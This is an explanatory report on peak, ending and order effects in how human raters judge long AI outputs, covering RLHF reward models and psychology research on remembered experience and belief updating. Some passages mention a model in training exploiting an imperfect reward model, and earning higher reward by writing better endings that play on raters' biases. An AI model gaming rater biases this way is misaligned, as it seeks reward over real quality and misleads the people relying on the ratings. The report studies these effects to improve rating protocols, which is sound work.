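# Peak, ending and order effects in how human raters judge long AI outputs

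## How people rate long AI outputs, and what the ratings are used for

Developers of AI language models ask people to judge the models' outputs, and use these judgments to train new models, rank existing ones and check automatic graders. Many of the outputs are now long, such as research reports, conversations with dozens of turns, and records of a program operating a computer for a hundred steps. Raters usually give a single overall score or choice. Psychologists who study summary judgments in other settings have found that the most intense moment, the ending or the beginning can count for more than it would in a plain average, and that tired judges rate differently from fresh ones. These are called peak, ending and order effects.

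### What raters read and what they give back

The simplest format is a choice between two answers. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor to Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

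Paid raters often get a finer scale. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter in a textbook on training models from human feedback, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie. Other interfaces ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a single answer, or just a thumbs up or down. Developers often discard the finer grades before training. In Anthropic's early work and elsewhere, they reduced the eight-point ratings to a win or loss.

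Raters of research reports spend much longer reading, but their answers are about as short. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree read pairs of reports and pick the one that was better "taken as a whole". They encouraged raters to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and allowed no ties. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts award gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, experts compared deliverables without knowing who or what had made them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. *Timeline-Bench* (2026) applied this format to video. It had 43 professional video editors choose between two cuts of the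 same footage "considering the complete viewing experience", and they could answer only after both videos had played to the end.

Experts often disagree on such choices. The GDPval graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed 55% of the time. The second figure rises to 82.9% if cases where only one of the two experts sees a tie get half credit instead of counting as disagreements. Hwang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different ideas of what makes a good report, so low agreement alone is not evidence of an order effect.

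Lambert reports that developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation. They can also collect one at every response, and the conversation then usually continues from the answer the rater chose. In the dataset behind *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. Some conversations are too long to read in full. For *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a test of long-term memory in language models, raters read the first 25 turns, 25 from the middle, some random turns after that and 25 near the end, and then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence.

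People who rate AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, judge a record of what the agent saw, thought and did. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) required the annotators for *OSReward* to go through every screenshot, thought and action, in runs of up to 100 steps, before marking a run as pass or fail. The annotators then gave each passed run two scores, one for how well the actions matched the request and one for how few steps the agent wasted, and tagged each failed run with the errors that made it fail. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers resolved disagreements. The 1,019 finished labels took roughly 800 hours of human work.

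Raters can also judge parts of an output separately. In a second version of their task, Hwang and colleagues asked experts to flag irrelevant passages as they read, to score how fully the report covered what they expected, and to check 5 to 8 central claims against the cited sources. That pushed the time for three reports up to 90 minutes. The longer time is probably part of the reason a single overall choice remains so common.

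### From one choice to a trained model

In the study by Lv and colleagues, a rater sees a research question at the top of the screen and two reports side by side, labelled "Report 1" and "Report 2". The rater reads both, picks one and explains the choice in a sentence or so. At least two more people judge the same pair, and the majority decides. The explanation goes to auditors and isn't used in training. After roughly 30 to 45 minutes of combined reading, the comparison adds the question, the two reports and a single bit recording the winner to the training data.

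In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many thousands of such bits to train a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Engineers take a trained language model, remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs one number. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model now produces a score *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects two such scores to the choice a rater will make:

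$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. The scores from a reward model trained on comparisons therefore don't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

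Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two outputs' scores is about 1, and if they pick A 90% of the time, it is about 2.2. Training doesn't use the raters' reasons, so the gap widens in the same way whether most of them prefer A for its better evidence or for its better last paragraph.

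The reward model then stands in for the raters. The language model in training writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, training can exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model instead of improving the answers. Developers may repeat this process several times. Lambert cites early versions of Claude and Llama 2, whose developers ran RLHF in multiple stages, and stresses that comparisons work best when the compared answers come from the model in training or a closely related one.

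Other training methods also depend on a human reader's overall choice between outputs. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model. Lv and colleagues used their comparisons, on over 5,000 questions, to train a model that writes a weighted checklist for each new question. That model received a reward of +1 when its checklist ranked the report people had preferred above the other one, and −1 otherwise. A language model then graded new reports against the checklists, and the grades served as the training signal for the report-writing agents.

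Rankings also use reward models. Arena has trained one on millions of visitors' votes and uses it to vote on newly released models, which produces a ranking in under an hour. One difficulty Arena lists, which matters a great deal for long outputs, is that the final vote in a conversation may reflect something that happened several turns earlier, and it is hard to tell what.

### Position weights, and when they are a bias

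Some notation makes it easier to say what could go wrong. Cut an output into *n* passages, and let *q*₁ to *q*ₙ be the quality of each one, as a careful reader would judge it separately. As a first approximation, the overall rating *R* is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + \dots + w_n q_n, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

If the passages are equally important, the position weight *wᵢ* of passage *i* depends only on its place in the text. A reader who weights every position equally gives each passage 1/*n*. Primacy means that the early weights are larger, and recency means that the late ones are. When the passages differ in importance, *wᵢ* also reflects importance, but swapping passages can isolate the effect of position. If passages *i* and *j* trade places with their content and importance unchanged, any change in the rating comes from position and is called an order effect. In the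 equal-importance case the change is (*wⱼ* − *wᵢ*)(*qᵢ* − *qⱼ*), which is zero if the two places carry equal weight. Swapping passages in a real report often breaks the argument, so the experiment is hard to run cleanly on the texts that matter most.

A small difference in how raters weight the parts of an output can flip a comparison. In an invented example, two reports each have a beginning, a middle and an end of equal importance. The parts of Report A have qualities 3, 3 and 6, and those of Report B have 5, 5 and 3. With even weights, A averages 4 and B about 4.3. With these averages as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 42% of the time. If raters of the same texts instead put 0.2 on the beginning, 0.2 on the middle and 0.6 on the end, A scores 4.8 and B 3.8, and A wins 73% of the time.

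The weighted sum is a simplification that fails in some predictable cases. One fabricated result can make a whole report useless, even if the other passages are good. Under the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge remembered experiences largely by their most intense moment and their last, an intense passage gains weight wherever it appears. The halo effect, in which one striking quality influences the ratings of the others, distorts the *q*'s before they are weighted. Still, the formula is good enough for stating most of the hypotheses.

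Designers of rating tasks sometimes set position weights by rule, without using the term. When Arena launched its agent leaderboard, it put approve and disapprove buttons on every turn, but only the last click on a task decided whether the task counted as a success (Arena revised its signals in November 2026). The last click therefore had a weight of 1 and earlier clicks had a weight of 0, although a user's last click may sum up the whole session. The reading plan in *Beyond a Million Tokens* skipped the turns between the 25th and the middle of the conversation, so nothing in those turns could affect the score.

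Uneven weights can be justified. A report's conclusion may deserve more weight than an aside, and it tends to come last. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) argues that checks of factual accuracy should penalise an error in key information more heavily than an error in a detail, though it says it is not entirely clear where the weights should come from. If *vᵢ* is the weight that passage *i* ought to have, given what the rating is meant to measure, then bias is the gap between *wᵢ* and *vᵢ*, and its effect on the rating is the sum of (*wᵢ* − *vᵢ*)*qᵢ*. Finding that raters favour endings therefore doesn't show that they are biased unless we have some view of what the *vᵢ* should be.

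The source of the *v*'s depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. If raters are extending the designers' judgment, the designers set the *v*'s and can overrule a rater who departs from them. If raters are giving evidence on whether a report is accurate, accuracy determines the *v*'s. The authority case is harder, because a representative public may be entitled to care most about endings. Even then, if a rater reversed a choice after seeing the same material in another order, it would be hard to call both choices considered preferences.

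Lv and colleagues let raters decide how much weight to give usefulness, completeness and the other qualities, because they want to capture how people trade these off. But they don't want raters to give parts of a report more weight because of where they appear, so they warn against settling on a preference after the first few paragraphs and require raters to read both reports in full.

### Three levels at which order can matter

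"Order" can refer to the sequence of passages inside one output, to which of two outputs the rater reads first, or to where a comparison falls in a rater's working day. Lv and colleagues took precautions for all three. The full read was meant to counter first impressions inside a report. They also randomised which report appeared as Report 1 and, to limit fatigue, capped the work at 30 pairs a day, with a break after at most four hours. The load can be heavier elsewhere, as in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), where the instructions assign 450 comparisons to each rater, with the A and B labels shuffled independently for every example.

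Shuffling the order in which outputs are shown works well against a preference for whichever comes first. Each model's answers appear first about half the time, so over many comparisons the preference adds noise instead of favouring one model. Shuffling the order of tasks does something similar for the effects of a long session, though it doesn't make a tired rater more careful. Neither kind of shuffling changes the order within an output. The model that wrote a report decided what to put first and last, and everyone who reads it from top to bottom reads it in that order. If raters overweight endings, every comparison is biased towards the output with the better ending, and a model in training can earn higher reward by writing better endings.

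That makes order inside the output the most worrying of the three, but it also has the fewest direct experiments on long AI responses, so much of the argument has to rest on studies of other tasks and on predictions. The first question is whether peaks, endings, beginnings and fatigue shift raters' judgments of long AI outputs, and by how much. The second is what a reward model learns from ratings biased in this way, and which behaviours it would then reward. The third is which rating protocols reduce the bias, and how much of raters' time they take.

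## Peaks and endings in remembered experience

Most of what psychologists know about peaks and endings comes from people rating their own pain or pleasure. In the best-known experiment, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues put 32 male students through two trials (*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, 1993). In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long one, he held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while hidden pumps slowly warmed the water to about 15°C, which most people still found painful, though less so. Each student then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus another 30 seconds.

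The students also turned a dial during each trial to report their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the readings were almost the same in both trials, at 8.4 and 8.3. In the last half-minute of the long trial they fell by 2.65 on average. Some students hardly noticed the warming. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 preferred the long trial, while the other 11 split 6 to 5 in favour of the short one. To check that the dial hadn't drawn attention to the ending, Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

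Most students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they chose by how they remembered the trials, and they preferred the memory of the long one. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with how uncomfortable they remembered each trial being, and at only 0.16 with how long they thought it had lasted. Kahneman and colleagues doubt, though, that anyone would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

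Colonoscopy patients showed the same pattern in a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe. The patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during procedures that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Their worst and final ratings predicted how they judged the whole procedure, both right afterwards and a month later, and its length had no significant effect. The doctor and nurse who attended each patient estimated the patient's overall discomfort without seeing the ratings, and their estimates also followed the worst and final moments. The pattern therefore isn't limited to people judging their own sensations.

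A later trial tested whether changing the end of a procedure changes how patients remember it. As Armitage (2025) recounts in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, researchers randomly assigned colonoscopy patients to the standard procedure or to one with a short extra interval at the end, during which the tip of the instrument stayed still. Patients who had the extra interval felt less pain in the final moments, remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and came back for repeat examinations more often. They didn't know about the manipulation, and Armitage notes that nobody has tested whether the effect still occurs when people know about it.

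### Snapshots and duration neglect

There are two simple ways in which a person might turn a stretch of experience into one judgment. If *u*(*t*) is how good or bad the person feels at time *t*, and the experience lasts until time *T*, the person could add up every moment, or could average a few remembered ones:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt \qquad\qquad R_{\text{snapshot}} = \frac{u_{\text{peak}} + u_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

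In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) compare one account of remembered experience to running a film in memory and another, the snapshot account, to looking through a few photographs. The snapshot account gives most moments a position weight of zero and divides the total weight between the peak and the end. Because the weights add up to 1 however long the experience lasts, extra time matters only if it changes the peak or the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman call this duration neglect, meaning that duration has little or no independent effect on how people judge an experience afterwards.

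They tested it on 32 students with plotless film clips, some pleasant (a puppy, penguins diving off a glacier) and some horrible (an amputation). Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, then marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line. The pleasant clips averaged 49.7 in the short versions and 52.9 in the long ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Length had some indirect effect because it changed how people felt while watching. The puppy clip grew dull, so that by the end of the long version the momentary rating had dropped slightly below neutral, and its overall score was three points lower than the short version's. In a second study, 96 people ranked the clips afterwards. Length had small effects on the rankings, and even smaller ones among those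 who had not been told about the task in advance and had to rank from memory.

The end of an experience seems to shape people's overall judgment only if they believe the experience is over. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an experiment in which strangers talked to each other in three half-hour sessions. Those who believed they would not meet again judged the whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the last session. The last session had no such influence on those who expected to meet again.

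The evidence so far doesn't distinguish the snapshot account from a plain average. The cold-water result rules out a simple sum of discomfort, but the extra half-minute was milder than the rest, so it also lowered the long trial's average. A study with invented data comes closer to separating the two accounts. People read series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else at five-minute intervals, and judged 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Adding the 4 lowers the plain average only from 5 to 4.75, but it lowers the average of peak and end from 8 to 6. Kahneman and colleagues report that, across all the series, peak and end together explained 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration added 3%.

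### Two answers, two winners

Which of these rules is right matters a good deal for a rater. In an invented example, a careful reader gives all six passages of answer A a 7 and scores those of answer B 5, 9, 4, 5, 6 and 8. A is solid throughout, while B is uneven but has one excellent passage and a strong finish. The last column of the table shows the result of putting each pair of scores into the Bradley-Terry formula.

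| Rule for the overall rating | Answer A | Answer B | Chance that a rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7 | 6.17 | 70% |
| Average of best passage and ending | 7 | 8.5 | 18% |
| Average of worst passage and ending | 7 | 6 | 73% |

Swapping B's first and last passages leaves its plain average at 6.17 but lowers its peak-end score from 8.5 to 7, the same as A's. The 1.5-point drop is due entirely to the change in order.

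The last row is there because "peak" is ambiguous for a text. The most intense moment of pain is also the worst, but a report can stand out for its best insight or its worst error. Which one a rater remembers may depend on what the rater expected. If a reader expects passages worth 7, B's 4 is more surprising than its 9, but if the reader expects 5, the 9 is more surprising. As language models improve and raters expect more of them, the worst error may become the peak more often, though this is a guess.

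Real raters probably combine averaging with the peak-end rule. If they give a share λ of the weight to the best passage and the ending, and the rest to the average, B's score is 6.17 + 2.33λ, which passes A's 7 once λ exceeds about 0.36. B can therefore win even among raters who mostly average, so it is useful to measure how much extra weight raters give to peaks and endings.

### Separating peak and end from the average

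*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes from earlier research. The peak-end measure correlated with overall judgments at 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), which corresponds to about a third of the variation. It predicted judgments better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend did, and the effect of duration was close to zero. But the average of all moments predicted judgments about as well as peak and end, so the meta-analysis leaves open whether people rely on peaks and endings instead of averaging.

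The difficulty is partly arithmetic, since the peak and the end are two of the numbers that go into the average. It also comes partly from differences between people. Someone who feels more discomfort than others at every moment will have a higher peak, ending and average, and will remember more discomfort, whichever of the three the memory draws on. Broader definitions of "peak" and "end" increase the overlap. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (2025), Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues analysed four weeks of happiness reports from each of 1,889 people. A person's single best report correlated with the four-week average at 0.57, and the last report at 0.63. For the best week and the last week, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.87, so either week would predict almost anything about as well as the average does.

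One remedy is to enter all the measures into a single statistical model and see what each adds. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) did this in *Mental effort and discomfort*, using a task closer to a rater's work than the cold-water task is. They had 401 students do sums on a screen in five to nine blocks and report their discomfort after each block. The hardest block was never first or last. A few minutes after finishing, the students rated their total discomfort. Peak and end together explained 73% of the variation in these ratings, and the average alone explained 74% (a correlation of 0.86). Adding the average to peak and end explained another 3.8 percentage points, while adding peak and end to the average explained another 2.4. Nearly all the predictive power was therefore shared, though average, peak and end each contributed a little separately. The number of blocks had no relation to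 remembered discomfort.

Scharbert and colleagues found a similar division in everyday life, with the average carrying much more weight than the best or last moment. When people rated the statement "In general, I feel happy" after the four weeks, the average of their reports had a standardised weight of 0.52, against 0.13 for their best moment and 0.14 for their last. Across all the question wordings and time spans tested, 10 of 18 peak and end effects were significant. When the researchers instead asked people to estimate their average response over the four weeks, the weights of the best and last moments shrank to 0.01 and 0.04, neither of them significant, although the best day and the best week kept a modest influence. Fewer people answered that version, so its estimates are less precise. Still, the result suggests a simple change to rating instructions. Asking for the average quality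 of the passages may produce a rating closer to the average than asking for an overall impression.

### Results that don't fit

In some experiments the ending does little to predict how people rate the whole experience. In *From Experience to Memory* (2019), Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes in which the viewer is an android brought to life by two delighted scientists. One scientist then kills the other and unplugs the android. The students retold the story, rated the whole film for pleasantness, and then rated each segment of their own retelling. Straight after the film, the most pleasant segment explained 41.9% of the variation in overall ratings, and the average of the segments explained 29.3%. The ending explained no significant share, even though the viewer's character dies in it. About a week later, the average was the best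 predictor, at 46.2%, against 29.1% for peak and end combined. Both times, the average also best predicted how emotionally stirred up people remembered being.

Strijbosch and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule doesn't extend to rich, varied experiences. But when people gave their overall rating immediately, the peak predicted it better than the average did. This result is more relevant to AI raters, who usually score an output as soon as they finish it. The percentages are imprecise because the study had only 40 participants. The students also rated the segments from memory after giving an overall rating, so a wish to be consistent could have pulled the average of the segments towards that rating.

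The evidence against a peak-end effect is clearer for simple pleasures. An earlier study reported that children were less happy with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone, as the peak-end rule predicts. Mah and Bernstein (2019) tried to reproduce this with 988 people aged 2 to 97, in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*. In the largest of their three experiments, people who received a Mars bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7, those who received a lollipop at 4.53, and those who received a Mars bar followed by a lollipop at 5.76. A Bayesian analysis of this experiment favoured no peak-end effect by 12 to 1. The two later experiments were smaller and their results less clear, and one, which used toys, slightly favoured an effect. Across all three, the evidence favoured no effect by nearly 8 to 1.

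These results also count against plain averaging. With only two gifts, the peak-end rule and the average predict the same rating, roughly 5.1 for the Mars bar and lollipop, but people's actual ratings were well above that. Mah and Bernstein suggest that people need no shortcut to judge an event this short and simple, because they can take in all of it at once.

A study of a vocabulary app found the opposite. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, Xie and Li (2026) had 32 students learn a few words on a phone, rate each screen while watching a replay, and then rate the whole session. Overall ratings correlated at 0.761 with the mean of the peak and end ratings and at 0.314 with the mean across all screens. In a second experiment, with 56 students, they added colour and a friendly cartoon to the "task complete" screen, the final check-in screen,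 both or neither. On a scale from −4 to 4, sessions with neither change averaged 1.60. The average was 2.60 when only the "task complete" screen was decorated, 2.69 when only the check-in screen was, and only 2.87 when both were.

Judging by the rates that Xie and Li report, a session had about 19 screens, so improving one of them by just over a point should have moved a plain average by less than a tenth of a point. The overall ratings moved by a full point. A chatbot's friendly sign-off might have a similar effect to the cheerful screen in this study. However, Xie and Li never decorated an ordinary screen in the middle of a session. A striking screen might have had the same effect anywhere, which would make the result more about salience than endings.

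Ratings collected all at once are weak evidence of whether the ending matters more than the rest of an experience. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, asked 324 patients to rate different parts of a consultation a few minutes after it ended. Trust in the doctor correlated at 0.861 with ratings of the end of the visit, 0.839 with ratings of the visit as it went along and 0.830 with ratings of moments the researchers had picked in advance as likely peaks. The correlation was highest for the ending, but only slightly, and patients who simply liked their doctor would have rated every part highly.

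The study's review of earlier work is more helpful. Li and colleagues describe the peak-end rule and an averaging rule as competing accounts, with the peak-end rule fitting better when an experience is emotionally intense and divides clearly into parts. Memories of whole days and holidays, which are less intense and less clearly divided than a colonoscopy, tend to follow the average. The influence of peaks and endings also fades over some weeks. Fredrickson (2000) had already called the evidence for the rule "robust, but qualified", and later studies have mostly added further qualifications.

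### From felt pain to the quality of a text

Reading a research report is rarely intense, which by this account should favour averaging. It also differs from reporting pain, because a patient describes a sensation that nobody else can check, while a rater judges an object that stays on the screen. Li and colleagues, who faced the same problem with clinic visits, argue that the general mechanism carries over from pain to judgments of quality, but the specific findings about pain do not. In both cases, they argue, people retrieve a few salient moments and give them extra weight. The doctors and nurses at the colonoscopies and the people who judged strings of numbers offer some evidence that the mechanism carries over, since both groups assessed something from the outside and relied on peaks and endings.

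Being able to reread an output probably weakens the peak-end effect. In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (2020), Lim, Yoon and colleagues had 66 men rate sequences of photographs, each shown for 1.3 seconds. The average rating of the individual photographs best predicted the overall rating, but the peak and end were also significant predictors. Lim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that suggest the effect depends on memory. In one, the effect disappeared when nothing distracted people from the sequence. In the other, people showed the effect when they saw a series as numbers but not when they saw it as a graph, which shows the whole series at once.

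An answer that fits on one screen is like the graph because a rater can see all of it while deciding, so there is little reason to expect a strong peak-end effect. Two reports that take 45 minutes to read are closer to the photographs. Raters can scroll back, but doing so takes effort, and few will do it for every passage. The video editors in *Timeline-Bench* were in nearly the same position as the people who watched film clips, because they could choose between two cuts only after both had played to the end. The effect should therefore grow with the length of the output and shrink with the ease of looking back, but this prediction comes from other tasks.

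Duration neglect is less likely to carry over to ratings of long AI outputs. In most of the founding studies, people judged one experience at a time and had no reason to think about its length. Li and colleagues point out that duration affects judgments again when something draws attention to it, and raters who see two reports side by side can easily notice a difference in length. Kahneman and colleagues also expected duration to matter when an experience is much longer or shorter than people anticipate, as when a simple question gets a ten-page answer.

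Which parts of an experience most affect a rating may depend as much on the kind of judgment as on the material. Hsu and colleagues cite research that distinguishes hedonic evaluations, which judge how pleasant something was, from informational ones, which judge what someone learned from it. Hedonic evaluations depended more on the final moments and on how the experience changed over time, while informational ones depended more on the beginning. A thumbs up at the end of a friendly conversation is largely hedonic, but a judgment of whether a report is accurate and complete is mostly informational, so the report's opening paragraphs may affect that rating more than its last ones.

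## When earlier or later information weighs more

One of the oldest findings about how people form impressions is that earlier information tends to weigh more. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people lists of adjectives describing an imaginary person and found that a list made a better impression when the flattering words came first. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* gives the example of a person described as "self-disciplined, logical, intelligent, gloomy, cynical, moody", whom people rate higher than someone described with the unflattering words first.

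Asch thought the first words change how people understand the rest, so that "intelligent" might sound colder after "cynical". Norman Anderson, who ran many of the later experiments, treated the impression as a weighted average in which each word keeps its value but later words count for less. Numbers help separate the two explanations, because 150 means the same thing wherever it comes in a list. In *Number averaging behavior*, Hendrick and Costantini (1970) read six numbers aloud to 17 students, one every two seconds, and asked them to guess the average. Three numbers were high and three were low, and the true average was always 95.8. The students guessed 101.7 on average when the high numbers came first and 85.1 when the low ones did. The high numbers averaged about 165 and the low ones about 26, so if the position weights add up to 1, the first three numbers had about 56% of the weight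 and the last three 44%.

Small changes to the task can turn primacy into recency. When Anderson asked people for a new guess after every number, he found strong recency. Hendrick and Costantini list similar reversals with adjectives. Recency appeared when people rated the person after each word, had to recall the words, or said each word aloud. All these tasks keep people attentive to the end of the list, so the primacy in the plain version probably comes from their attention fading. Hendrick and Costantini concluded that primacy should generally occur only when people give a single response at the end, which is how most people rate a long AI output.

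### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model meant to explain when people show primacy and when they show recency. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, restate its equations. A person starts with a belief *S*₀ between 0 and 1, such as how likely it is that a report is sound. This is the anchor. Each new item then adjusts it:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

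Here *S*ₖ₋₁ is the belief before item *k*, *s*(*x*ₖ) is the value the person gives the item on its own, *R* is the reference point the item is compared with, and *w*ₖ is the strength of the adjustment. In *evaluation* mode, people treat each item as evidence for or against something, so item values run from −1 to +1 and *R* is 0. In *estimation* mode, people try to put a value on something. Item values run from 0 to 1, *R* is the current belief, and the belief moves part of the way towards each new item, as a running average does.

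The strength of the adjustment depends on the current belief:

$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if } s(x_k) \le R \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s(x_k) > R \end{cases}$$

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure the person's sensitivity to bad and good items respectively. A bad item lowers a high belief more than it lowers a low one, and a good item raises a low belief more. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) calls this both the contrast effect and a surprise effect.

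Suppose a reader in evaluation mode starts with a neutral belief of 0.5 and full sensitivity (α = β = 1), then reads one good passage worth +0.5 and one bad passage worth −0.5. If the good passage comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the bad passage then halves it to 0.375. If the bad passage comes first, the belief falls to 0.25, and the good passage then closes half of the remaining distance to 1, which gives 0.625. In both orders, the final belief differs from neutral in the direction of the last passage.

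For a good item of strength *g* and a bad one of strength *b*, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by αβ*gb*, whatever the starting belief. In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two good items give the same result in either order because each closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. Order doesn't matter for two bad items either, because each removes a fixed share of the current belief. So in evaluation mode the model predicts recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence.

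*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) reports estimates by 315 physicians, taken from an earlier study, that allow a rough check. The physicians judged how likely it was that a patient had an infection, starting at 0.67. One group read her history and examination first, which raised the estimate to 0.78, and then her laboratory results, which lowered it to 0.51. The other group read the laboratory results first, which lowered the estimate to 0.44, and then the history and examination, which raised it to 0.59. The laboratory results lowered the estimate by 35% when read second and 34% when read first, very nearly the fixed share that the model requires. The history and examination closed 33% of the distance to certainty when read first and 27% when read second, a looser fit. If we take each item's strength from the group that read it first, the model predicts final estimates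 of 0.51 and 0.63. The actual estimates were 0.51 and 0.59.

Other equations can produce recency too. The same paper describes an experiment in which 291 people judged fictitious criminal cases. A rival model that uses probability rules from quantum theory fitted their answers better than two older models of order effects.

### One judgment or many

The physicians gave an estimate after each item, which psychologists call step-by-step judgment. In end-of-sequence judgment, a person takes everything in and answers once. Hogarth and Einhorn gave two nearly identical equations for this case. One starts from the person's prior belief, and the other uses the first item as the anchor:

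$$S_k = s(x_1) + w_k\,[\,s(x_2, \dots, x_k) - R\,]$$

The term *s*(*x*₂, …, *x*ₖ) is a combined value for everything after the first item, possibly a weighted average. Primacy follows if the single adjustment is too small. For example, if a text has six equally important passages and the first is both anchor and reference point, the reader would have to move five-sixths of the way from the first passage towards the average of the other five for the first to count no more than each of the others.

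Complexity changes the prediction. As Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, explain, Hogarth and Einhorn thought that combining many complicated items in one final judgment demands too much of memory. People then fall back on updating as they go, even if nobody asks for their view until the end, and the most recent items carry extra weight. Length pushes the other way. In long series, Hogarth and Einhorn expected attention to flag, so that each new item moves the belief less. For mixed evidence, the predictions are:

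| Material | One judgment at the end | A judgment after each item |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Primacy | Recency |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | A push towards primacy | A push towards primacy |

### How well the predictions hold

For short series, the best-supported prediction is that people who judge step by step will give later information more weight (recency). Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, gave 251 experienced auditors detailed audit scenarios in four experiments. Order made no significant difference when the evidence was all positive or all negative. In the two experiments with mixed evidence, auditors who gave a judgment after each piece showed recency both times. Auditors who gave one judgment at the end showed recency in one and no order effect in the other.

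Legal studies disagree even more. Qiao and Lagnado list several older experiments in which the side that presented first had the advantage, and more in which the side that presented last did. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite research in which jurors formed an account of events early and tended to reach verdicts that agreed with it. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in when the researchers asked for a judgment, so Qiao and Lagnado compared the two response modes directly. They had 159 people read about a fictional case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. The case was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British woman who was convicted of killing her two baby sons and later cleared.

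People who gave a judgment after every piece of evidence estimated the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Their verdicts shifted in the same direction. People who saw each side's evidence as a block and gave a judgment after each block showed no significant order effect. In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a block, and the order again made no significant difference (61% against 55%). Coming last therefore seems to have helped a side mainly when people judged its evidence one piece at a time.

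Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge evidence as a whole build a story to explain it, and that the order of the pieces has little effect on the story. This contradicts the model, which predicts recency for a task as complex as theirs. They acknowledge, though, that the case may not have been complex enough to make people switch to updating their judgment after each piece.

They also asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and if innocent. In the step-by-step group, estimates of guilt mostly matched what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives when applied to those answers. Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order if the answers stay the same, so some of the recency effect may have come from people judging the same piece of evidence to be stronger when it arrived later. If something similar happens with a long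 text, a weak passage near the end might both look worse to a rater and count for more than it would near the beginning.

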